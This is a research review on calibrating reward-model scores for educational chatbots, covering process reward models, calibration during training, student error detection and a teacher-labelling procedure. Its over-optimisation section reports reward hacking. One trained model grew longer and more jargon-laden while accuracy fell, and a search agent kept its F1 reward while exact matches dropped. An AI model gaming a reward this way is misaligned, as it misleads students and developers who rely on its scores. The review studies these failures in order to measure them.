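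Using the score to choose or train answers can make the displayed probability of correctness either too high or too low. Suppose a developer replaces a chatbot that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, and 80% of correct answers still get a high score. If the share of wrong answers that get a high score doubles from 20% to 40%, then 89% of high-scoring answers are correct, up from 80%. The displayed probability is now too low, but the reward model catches a smaller share of the errors. The developer needs to measure both calibration and the share of errors caught again with each new chatbot.

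### Reward models that score each step

The most detailed evidence on how calibration depends on the chatbot and the question comes from process reward models, which score a solution step by step. Developers often read the score after a step as the chance that the chatbot will reach the right final answer if it continues from there. That chance depends on which chatbot continues, but the reward model is given only the text. If one chatbot would finish a half-written solution correctly 80% of the time and another only 40%, a single score can't be right for both.

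*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured the chance that a partial solution to a mathematics problem leads to the right answer. Six language models wrote solutions, then continued eight times from each step of their own solutions, and the researchers counted how many continuations reached the right answer. The scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open reward model at the time, were mostly higher than these measured success rates.

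Park and colleagues corrected the scores with quantile regression. Using continuations for 500 training problems, they fine-tuned the reward model to estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. The table gives Brier scores for the original scores and for the 50th-percentile estimates. MATH500 resembles the training problems, while AIME's competition problems are much harder. R1-Qwen 7B is a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

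| Answering model | Test | Accuracy of single answers | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 23% | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH500 | 80% | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 76% | 0.148 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AIME | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME | 9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | AIME | 14% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

(The outcome in these Brier scores is the share of successful continuations rather than 0 or 1, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.)

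On MATH500, the original scores had the largest error for the weakest model. On AIME, they had the largest error for R1-Qwen, the strongest of the three, perhaps because its wrong solutions look more convincing. The correction reduced the error in every case. The corrected error of 0.003 for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is nearly perfect, but always predicting failure would probably do about as well, because the model almost never solves an AIME problem.

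Simpler corrections such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use only the score, generally failed on AIME. The fine-tuned model can also use the question's content and the step's position.

The overconfidence had a practical cost when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many answers to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

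log(0.01) / log(1 − p).

The number of attempts is 7 for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. With the original scores, the system nearly always stopped after one attempt, and Llama 3.2 1B got 23% of MATH500 problems right. With the corrected scores, it averaged about 41 attempts and got 46% right, close to the 48% it reached with 64 attempts on every problem.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, tried a different correction based on optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It uses the reward model's internal state to map the original scores to a distribution of success rates. A developer can then read off any percentile, and unlike with quantile regression, a higher percentile never gives a lower estimate. The table shows the Brier scores of both methods for the same reward model.

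| Answering model | Test | Original scores | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 0.352 | 0.231 | 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AIME | 0.449 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | AIME | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.295 |

Optimal transport did better in all four rows, though only barely for R1-Qwen on AIME, where its ECE was still 0.42. The MATH500 results are probably too favorable because they include problems the researchers used for fitting.

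The comparison also doesn't settle which method is better, because Ma and colleagues trained only a new output layer for quantile regression, while Park and colleagues also adjusted some of the reward model's internal weights. The two papers also report considerably different Brier scores for the original reward model (0.716 and 0.414 for R1-Qwen on AIME), so only comparisons within each table are safe.

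A correction can also make the scores less accurate. With Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, optimal transport raised R1-Qwen's Brier score on AIME from 0.172 to 0.466, and quantile regression raised it to 0.310. Ma and colleagues note that their method depends on how well the reward model ranks solutions and is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems. Both papers cover only mathematics.

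### Calibration while a chatbot trains

Training changes the chatbot's answers at every step, so a calibration test done beforehand may soon be out of date. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose offline tests appear earlier, also measured calibration while using the score to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems (25,600 answers per run), and training made answers with above-average rewards for their problem more likely.

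The reward was the decision model's probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers had fitted a Platt curve to this probability on 1,024 answers from four other chatbots and then left the curve unchanged. Another run used the token-probability judge, fitted on the same answers. The researchers checked every answer against the key but didn't use the key for training in either run.

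| | Decision model | Token-probability judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean reward minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both rewards were too low on average, and the decision model's gap stayed nearly constant throughout training. If the chatbot had learned to write wrong answers that scored well, the mean reward should have risen relative to accuracy. The chatbot's answers got longer, but by almost the same amount as in a run that used the answer key as the reward, so the extra length was probably useful reasoning.

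Training raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model, to 75.5% with the token-probability judge, and to 76.9% with the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%. The difference between the two judges is within the noise, so better calibration didn't clearly produce a better chatbot. One reason is that training compared answers to the same problem, so scoring errors common to all of them cancelled out. Also, in 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all right or all wrong, which limited how much a better reward could improve training.

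Calibration was worse (ECE 0.11) in the separate run mentioned earlier, on 1,758 problems that the chatbot mostly failed. The average reward in that run was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The decision model still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, only about 58% of the accepted answers were correct.

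A change in the base rate of correct answers would explain the direction of the error in both runs. Of the answers used to fit the curve, 36% were correct. The chatbot was probably right much more often than that on the full set of problems, where the probabilities were too low. It was right only 17% of the time on the hard problems, where the probabilities were too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the curve on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this during training.

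This is the most direct evidence on calibration during training, but it covers only mathematics and comes from one small chatbot, trained once with each reward. None of the runs used an ordinary reward model that gives a single score. Such a model might do much worse, since its raw scores were far more overconfident in the offline tests.

### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation happens when training or selection keeps raising the score but the answers stop improving and eventually get worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

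*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a useful score can fail this way. A chatbot gives one of three answers to a question. The first has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the second has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The chatbot gives each of these 49% of the time. It gives the third answer 2% of the time. That answer has a quality of 0.4, but a misleading feature raises its score to 0.64, the highest of the three. Best-of-N produces the following averages in this example.

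| N | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few answers to choose from, the system usually avoids the second answer and shows the first, but with 100 it nearly always finds the third. A developer who labelled 100 single answers to check calibration would see the third answer only about twice, so the check would give little warning.

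Miscalibration alone doesn't cause this, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on whether the errors favor particular answers that optimisation can find. With some scores, quality may improve steadily or decline from the start instead of rising and then falling.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in legal question answering, where the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of training while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so a student might well have found them more convincing.

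Rewards calculated from a reference answer can fail too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on F1, a measure that gives partial credit. The agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Balashankar and colleagues found that training on an answer's rank among other answers to the same question, instead of its raw score, reduced reward hacking. A rank can't exceed 1, which limits the benefit of an extreme score, but wrong answers can still rank high. Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the chatbot changes. The survey reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each further round helps less.

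## Studies of learners and of confidence scores in education

Experts can often tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, but students usually ask because they don't know the subject yet, so they are more likely to learn the error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes errors in feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Some were easy to spot, such as feedback that added birds and fish to a question about dog and cat ownership. Others were convincingly worded explanations that were wrong or insufficient for the course. The paper suggests that students may even learn from catching an obvious error, but a convincing one can teach them a wrong concept without anyone noticing.

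Chatbots can also make the same mistakes as students. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a university course on visual data analysis. When GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong option 56% of the time, averaged over 12 versions of the prompt. The figure was 24% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. A student who shares the misconception has little reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

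### How often students notice errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. A button under every response let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

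According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a press release from Li's university, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, while a group whose chatbot made none averaged 60% to 66% on the same problems. Undetected errors also reduced participants' belief in their own ability.

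Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Accuracy on the practice problems fell most among women and among people who knew little about statistics beforehand.

Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or has learned something wrong. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, partly because it sounded eloquent and confident. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Several of the reward models tested earlier favor confident wording, so training a chatbot with one of them could make its errors harder for students to catch.

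The 15% figure measures reporting, so some participants may have noticed an error and not pressed the button. The large drop in accuracy suggests most did not notice. The planted errors concerned the topics of the practice problems, so a typical chatbot error might reduce accuracy less.

The low reporting rate matters for calibration because a developer might use students' complaints as correctness labels. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and students report 15% of the errors, the developer would count only three wrong answers. A score of 0.97 for every answer would then look perfectly calibrated, even though only 80 of the answers are correct.

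### Warnings that are the same for every answer

A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot's writing. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies but didn't lead them to use other resources more.

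A chatbot that always sounds unsure gives the student no information about which answers to doubt. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a student has time to check 20 of them. Because every answer carries the same warning, the student can only pick at random and will find about four of the 20 errors. The table uses invented figures to show what a calibrated score could add.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
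|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

A student who checks the 20 answers with a score of 0.4 finds 12 errors instead of four. This score has an AUROC of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.708 that Agnihotri and Kapoor measured for an open reward model on single answers. But eight wrong answers still score 0.9, and students might check those less carefully than they would without a score.

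The follow-up is therefore weak evidence for or against calibrated scores. The warning it tested was unrelated to the chance of error, so the mixed learning results don't show that a calibrated score would fail. They also don't show that one would work, and learners may have adopted fewer errors simply because they used the chatbot less. Li and colleagues suggest making the signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot.

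Two classroom experiments also tested general warnings. In one, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment. They first answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained the question badly, and marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1. Yet the students' confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

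For some of these students, the tutor ended every response with a reminder to check its accuracy. Of those who saw it, 42% kept their original answer, compared with 36% of the others. Bo and colleagues conclude that such disclaimers may reduce overreliance on wrong advice. The reminder would presumably also discourage students from following good advice, because it appeared whether or not the tutor was right.

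In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) gave 252 school students one of two versions of a mathematics tutoring system. The versions were identical except that one warned students that the system could make mistakes. Students who saw the warning asked for significantly more hints. A warning can therefore change how students work even if it doesn't indicate how reliable any particular hint is.

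The case for answer-specific scores comes mostly from research on AI recommendations in general. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores for individual tasks made users more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. In another experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected what users believed about an answer, but the accuracy users had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. This could be a problem for students who miss most of a chatbot's errors, because they will overestimate its accuracy and may ignore a low score that is right.

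Students may also use answers they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations from people and from an AI system. They tended to trust the human experts more but rely on the AI more, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. The study is very small, but it suggests that a well-calibrated low score might change a student's opinion of an answer without changing how the student uses it.

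### Confidence scores in automated grading

The closest educational evidence on calibration comes from automated grading, where a language model judges a student's answer. These studies test general language models rather than reward models trained on preference pairs, and they don't test whether a chatbot's answers to students are correct.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open models with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters. For each decision, a model read a question, a student's answer and one rubric item, then judged whether the answer satisfied the item. One data set contained long chemistry answers, and the other two contained short answers on science and electronics. The researchers measured the models' confidence in their own verdicts in three ways:

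- **Self-reported confidence.** The model states a number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model judges the answer five times, and the confidence is the share of votes for the majority verdict.
- **Token probability.** The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its "yes" or "no".

The table gives average ECE and Brier scores. The AUROC column shows the range across the three data sets, averaged separately over small and large models.

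| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.56–0.66 |

Self-reported confidence had the lowest ECE on all three data sets, for both small and large models, and it needs one call to the model instead of five. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.100 and AUROC of 0.668.

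These results are still poor. The models' verdicts were right about 70% to 78% of the time, yet 86% of the self-reported and token-probability confidences were above 0.8. With repeated sampling, all five votes agreed in 89.5% of cases, so average confidence was about 0.97, but average accuracy was about 0.74. This 0.23 gap accounts for essentially all of the method's ECE.

If a model is right 74% of the time, always stating a confidence of 0.74 gives a Brier score of 0.192, which is lower, and so better, than the average for any of the three methods. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy also gives a better score for each combination of method, data set and model size that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report. They did not fit a correction to the raw confidences. A Platt curve would probably remove much of the overconfidence, but not raise the low AUROCs.

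Low discrimination limits how much grading a school could automate. Using the large models' self-reported confidence, an average of 31% of grading decisions on short science answers could be automated with an error rate of at most 10%, compared with only 4% on long chemistry answers.

A developer could use a similar grader to check a chatbot's answers, but would first have to convert its confidence in each verdict into a probability that the answer is right. For example, 90% confidence that an answer is wrong means a 10% chance that it is right. The grader would also usually have to work without a rubric, since students can ask questions that no teacher has prepared for. That could make the task harder than the one in the study.

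### Passing doubtful decisions to a larger model

Confidence can be useful even if no student or teacher sees it. In a grading cascade, a small, cheap model makes every decision first and passes those with low confidence to a larger model. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the online learning platform Khan Academy on 1,200 conversations in which an AI system asked high-school students to explain their reasoning on a mathematics problem. Three experts judged whether the students had met each criterion, which gave 2,100 decisions with a majority label.

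Burleigh ran three pairs of models and chose a confidence threshold for each. The table shows the accuracy and confidence of the small models, and how much each cascade saved compared with using the large model for everything.

| Small model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Threshold | Decisions passed on | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 0.042 | 0.77 | 7% | 76% |
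| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 0.073 | 0.80 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 0.097 | 0.99 | 13% | 81% |

Claude Haiku's confidence was much better than that of any grader in the previous study. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.802 for the Claude cascade and 0.819 for the large model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. For Gemini, kappa fell from 0.810 with the large model alone to 0.783 with the cascade, a small but statistically significant drop.

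Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 1. Its ECE was a seemingly acceptable 0.097, mainly because about 90% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, was underconfident, so its cascade escalated almost half of all decisions, including many that the small model had judged correctly. Its threshold was close to Claude Haiku's, yet it escalated nearly seven times as many decisions, so a threshold chosen for one model shouldn't be reused for another.

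Confidence was less useful when the experts disagreed. On the 90% of decisions where all three agreed, Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 and its ECE was 0.051. On the other 10%, its AUROC fell to 0.620 and its ECE rose to 0.209. The majority label is less reliable on these decisions, so some of the apparent miscalibration may be reasonable uncertainty. The same would happen with factual questions on which teachers disagree.

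The results cover only seven criteria on four mathematics problems, all with substantial agreement between experts. But the design could suit a student chatbot, which could send low-scoring answers to a larger model or a teacher so that students would never have to interpret the scores.

### Reward models for tutoring

Developers of tutoring chatbots often want a reward for good teaching, which is different from a reward for correct answers. Many good tutoring messages don't state a fact. For example, when a student calculates 6 × 9 + 2 as 99, the chatbot could explain the order of operations or reply, "Great try! What was your first step?" Human annotators preferred the question. A probability of correctness would be meaningless for it because it makes no claim that could be right or wrong.

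In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained small Bradley–Terry models to score replies to students' mistakes. Their four annotators agreed on a ranking of what matters in a reply. The top criteria were being factually correct, not contradicting the student's correct work, and not adding irrelevant material. They treated two replies that both failed on these points as equally poor.

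The training labels give facts less weight. Petukhova and Kochmar ranked existing replies by a weighted sum of eight ratings, such as whether the reply locates the mistake and whether its tone is encouraging. The maximum score is 4.55 points, and revealing a wrong final answer lowers the score by only 0.125 points more than revealing the right one. A reply with a factual error may also lose up to a point for poor guidance, but none of the eight ratings measures correctness alone.

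They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write improved and worsened versions of replies, including some with deliberate factual errors. The best model, with half a billion parameters, chose the reply that people preferred in 74% of 414 test pairs, compared with 64% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested on single answers. Two training sets reached 74%. One added only replies that better identified the mistake, and the other added only replies that focused better on the student's misunderstanding. Neither included the pairs with deliberate factual errors, and adding all the synthetic pairs, including those, gave 69%. The 74% is therefore evidence that the model's scores match people's preferences, but not that they detect false statements.

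Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EduAlign*, trained a reward model called Edu-RM that scores an answer from 0 to 5 on each of helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. It does not score correctness separately. Factual accuracy counts mainly towards helpfulness, which also covers respect for others, social responsibility and caution about risks. Under the instructions, factual errors may also lower the other two scores if the errors make the guidance misleading or unsuitable for the learner.

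The helpfulness rubric's description of a 5 includes "factual integrity", and its description of a 0 includes "clear misinformation". The descriptions of scores from 1 to 4 don't mention factual errors, so it is unclear what score a polite, responsible answer with one wrong date should get. A 4 would be easy to justify. Dividing that score by 5 gives 0.8, but nothing in the rubric connects this number to an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

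Song and colleagues compared Edu-RM's scores with the judgments of ten education experts on 500 answers. The correlation was 0.76 for helpfulness, 0.84 for personalisation and 0.89 for creativity, so agreement was weakest for helpfulness, the score that includes factual accuracy. Correlation also does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall, because adding one point to every score would leave it unchanged.

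Other tutoring rewards differ in whether they include correctness. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) trains a tutor with a judge that awards one point for each of five teaching qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. None of these is correctness, so a conversation could get full marks despite a factual error. *PEARL* (2026) includes accuracy and gives the judge a reference solution, which should make mistakes easier to find. But its reward also covers qualities such as emotional support and Socratic guidance, so a developer who wanted a probability of correctness would have to calibrate the accuracy rating separately on labelled answers.

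### How accurate course chatbots are

The share of correct answers varies between educational chatbots, so the same score can mean different things for different chatbots. Soliman, Kotte and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Chatbots for Scalable Educational Support in Higher Education* (2025), tested the BiWi AI Tutor, which uses GPT-3.5 and course documents to answer questions from student teachers in Germany. Five instructors judged its answers to 60 questions and, by majority vote, rated 80% correct: 85% for organisational questions, such as exam dates, and 75% for questions about seminar readings. Soliman and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 88% for MoodleBot, a course chatbot tested with 46 students.

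In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a GPT-4 assistant available to about 2,000 students in six computer science courses. They checked 200 conversations per course and judged most responses correct and helpful, and a small share unhelpful or wrong.

The material given to a chatbot can matter as much as the choice of model. In the test by Stamatakis and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered an average of 58% of the questions fully correctly without the lecture slides and 85% with them. A score calibrated with the slides available would therefore be too high when the system fails to find the right slides. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.80 would then correspond to only about a 0.50 probability that the answer is correct, assuming the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before.

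Accurate answers don't necessarily help students. Stamatakis and colleagues gave some master's students GPT-4o's answers and explanations during a test, including its wrong answers. Scores generally did not improve.

The error rate was much lower in mathematics tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted messages on Eedi's mathematics platform, and human tutors could revise each one before the student saw it. Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* reports factual errors in 0.1% of 3,617 AI-generated messages.

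The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with little or no editing, so they must have changed many messages that were factually correct. A score calibrated to tutors' approval would average about 0.76 on these drafts, but one calibrated to factual correctness would average about 0.999. With only about four factual errors, it would be almost impossible to measure how well any score separates correct messages from incorrect ones.

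None of the published descriptions of these chatbots mentions showing students a reward score or withholding answers that score below a threshold. The BiWi AI Tutor uses a scoring model to rank passages from the course documents by relevance to the question, and passes the top five to the chatbot. The chatbot can still misread a highly relevant passage, so a high relevance score doesn't mean the answer is correct. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors decided which messages reached the students.

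## How to measure calibration for an educational chatbot

A school or developer can find out what reward scores mean for its own students by having teachers label several hundred answers. The table divides this work into eight steps and gives the support for each. No published study has tested all eight steps together.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim the score will support | Reasoning |
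| 2. Sample real questions and the answers students would see | Reasoning, with published data on what students ask |
| 3. Have teachers label correctness without seeing the score | Published practice for independent labelling, reasoning for hiding the score |
| 4. Split by question and fit the conversion on one part | Published evidence |
| 5. Report several measures, with intervals | Published evidence |
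| 6. Break the results down by subject, grade level, language and difficulty | Published evidence |
| 7. Set a threshold from the costs of wrong and withheld answers | Published theory and tests, but the costs are a judgment |
| 8. Repeat after any change of model, prompt or syllabus | Published evidence that calibration shifts, reasoning for the schedule |

### The claim and the sample

The developer first writes down the claim that the score represents, such as "this answer contains no factual error". Similar-sounding claims can have very different base rates. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) reports that a chatbot for a large university mathematics class answered 75.3% of the sampled student questions fully correctly, but only 44.7% of its answers fully matched what the student seemed to want. A score calibrated to correctness would on average be about 30 percentage points too high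 for a student who reads it as the chance of a useful answer.

*How Do I ...?* (2026) classified 943 questions from one set of student conversations with a chatbot and 5,170 from another, and found that most were about how to do something rather than about a fact. For these, the claim being scored could be that the steps work if the student follows them. If the claim doesn't fit a kind of question, the developer should leave those questions out of the test and show no score for them.

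The sample should be random real conversations, with students' names removed and enough earlier messages to make sense of a follow-up like "why?". Textbook questions are easier to label, but they are usually clearer than what students type. If the system generates eight answers and shows the highest-scoring one, the teachers should label that one, because choosing answers by score changes how often a high-scoring answer is right.

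The sample also needs to include answers that the system would withhold for their low scores. Without them, the developer can't tell how many correct answers the system withholds.

### Labels from teachers

Teachers need a rule for partly correct answers before they start grading. In the mathematics class, 75% of the answers were fully correct and another 12% were mostly correct. Scores averaging 0.87 would match the accuracy if the mostly correct answers counted as right, but would be 12 points too high if they counted as wrong. One workable rule is to count an answer as wrong if a student who believed all of it would lose marks.

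*Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025) describes a useful way to train annotators, although its annotators rated teaching quality, not just correctness. Two graduate students in education first rated the same 20 answers and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers clarified the rubric. The researchers checked agreement again after 80 answers, when there was still time to fix problems. At the end, a researcher went through the remaining differences with both annotators.

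Agreement on correctness is often high. In the mathematics class, it was 92%, compared with 62% for relevance. In *ClassAid* (2026), a system for classroom programming exercises, two instructors independently rated the feedback on 274 randomly sampled student questions and agreed 94.71% of the time.

These percentages can be misleading when most answers are right. If two teachers each marked a random 95% of the answers as right, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them on average. The developer should therefore also report Cohen's kappa and the number of answers that both teachers marked as wrong. A third teacher can settle the disputed answers, but the developer should also calculate the results without those answers.

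The teachers who check the answers shouldn't see the score. Someone who sees 0.95 next to an answer may check it less carefully and miss an error, which would make the score look better calibrated than it is. This concern is based on reasoning rather than a tested result, but hiding the score takes almost no effort.

### How many answers to label

Ordinary sampling arithmetic gives the number of answers needed to estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence:

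n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |

About 139 labelled answers are enough to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points. A developer needs that many for each group they want to report on. If half of all answers score above the threshold, the developer needs to label about 278 answers to get 139 above it. Doing this separately for five equally common subjects takes about 1,390 labelled answers.

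The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the sample includes five answers per student, and their correctness has a within-student correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many answers, or about 250 instead of 139. Sampling one question per student avoids this problem.

### Labels from a language model

Professional fact-checking of 600 long answers would cost about $51,000 at the rate of roughly $85 per answer that Niwa and colleagues reported. A language model can label them for far less, but its mistakes change the shape of the calibration curve.

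Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect. If a group of answers has a true accuracy θ, the share that the model marks right is on average

(q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of right answers it marks right and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. In one of their examples, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. The table applies those rates to a perfectly calibrated score.

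| Score and true share correct | Share the model marks right |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 |

The curve is too flat, so the score looks overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom. A developer who fitted a new conversion to these labels would change an accurate score of 0.95 to 0.87 and an accurate score of 0.20 to 0.42, making a probably wrong answer look much more likely to be right.

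If the developer knows both rates, they can invert the formula: (0.87 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.95. Estimating the rates requires answers that both teachers and the model have labelled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points required about 200 such answers, even with unlimited labels from the model.

If a model judges answers poorly, using its labels may not reduce the number of answers teachers have to label. Suppose teachers label 200 random answers, of which 160 are right. Those labels alone give the accuracy to within about 5.5 percentage points. Using them to correct a very large number of labels from the model in the example gives a wider margin of about 7.8 points. If the model correctly judged about 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers, the margin would shrink to about 3.4 points, the same as labelling some 550 answers by hand.

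*Noisy but Valid* (2026) works out when a test based on a judge's labels and a small human-labelled set is more powerful than one based on human labels alone. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrected estimates can become unstable when the human-labelled set is small, and depend on how representative that set is.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that label errors unrelated to the score only pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the score both depend on a common feature, such as length, the AUROC can be too high or too low. In the paper's experiments, answer length seemed competitive as a predictor of correctness when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity,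 but it ranked last when language models labelled the answers.

A reward model may favor confident wording. If the judge that labels answers right or wrong favors it too, confident wrong answers get both a high score and the label "right", so the calibration curve overstates accuracy at high scores. Santilli and colleagues found that language models used as judges agreed with human annotators better than the other automatic methods did, but still recommend checking them against people before each new use.

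A second language model is a weak check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary language models used as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge model built for making decisions.

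The judge's instructions also matter. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, the labelling prompt told a language model to mark an answer wrong if it saw evidence of an error and right otherwise, so any wrong answer whose error it missed counted as correct. Giving the judge a "can't tell" option would let the developer send the answers it can't judge to a teacher.

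A reasonable compromise is to have a language model label every answer and have teachers label a random sample from each score range. The developer can then estimate the language model's error rates separately for high and low scores, since the rates may differ.

### Fitting the conversion and reporting the results

The developer fits the conversion on one part of the labelled questions and tests it on the other, and no question appears in both. Before training their chatbot, Agnihotri and Kapoor removed every practice problem whose text matched a test problem. Students often ask the same worksheet question in slightly different words, so all versions of a question should go in the same part.

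About 100 labels were enough to fit a Platt curve in one set of tests, so a developer with 700 labelled answers could use 100 to fit the curve and keep 600 to test it.

The report should include a reliability diagram showing the number of answers at each point, the Brier score next to that of a constant prediction, the AUROC and the ECE. ECE alone shouldn't be the basis for choosing a model.

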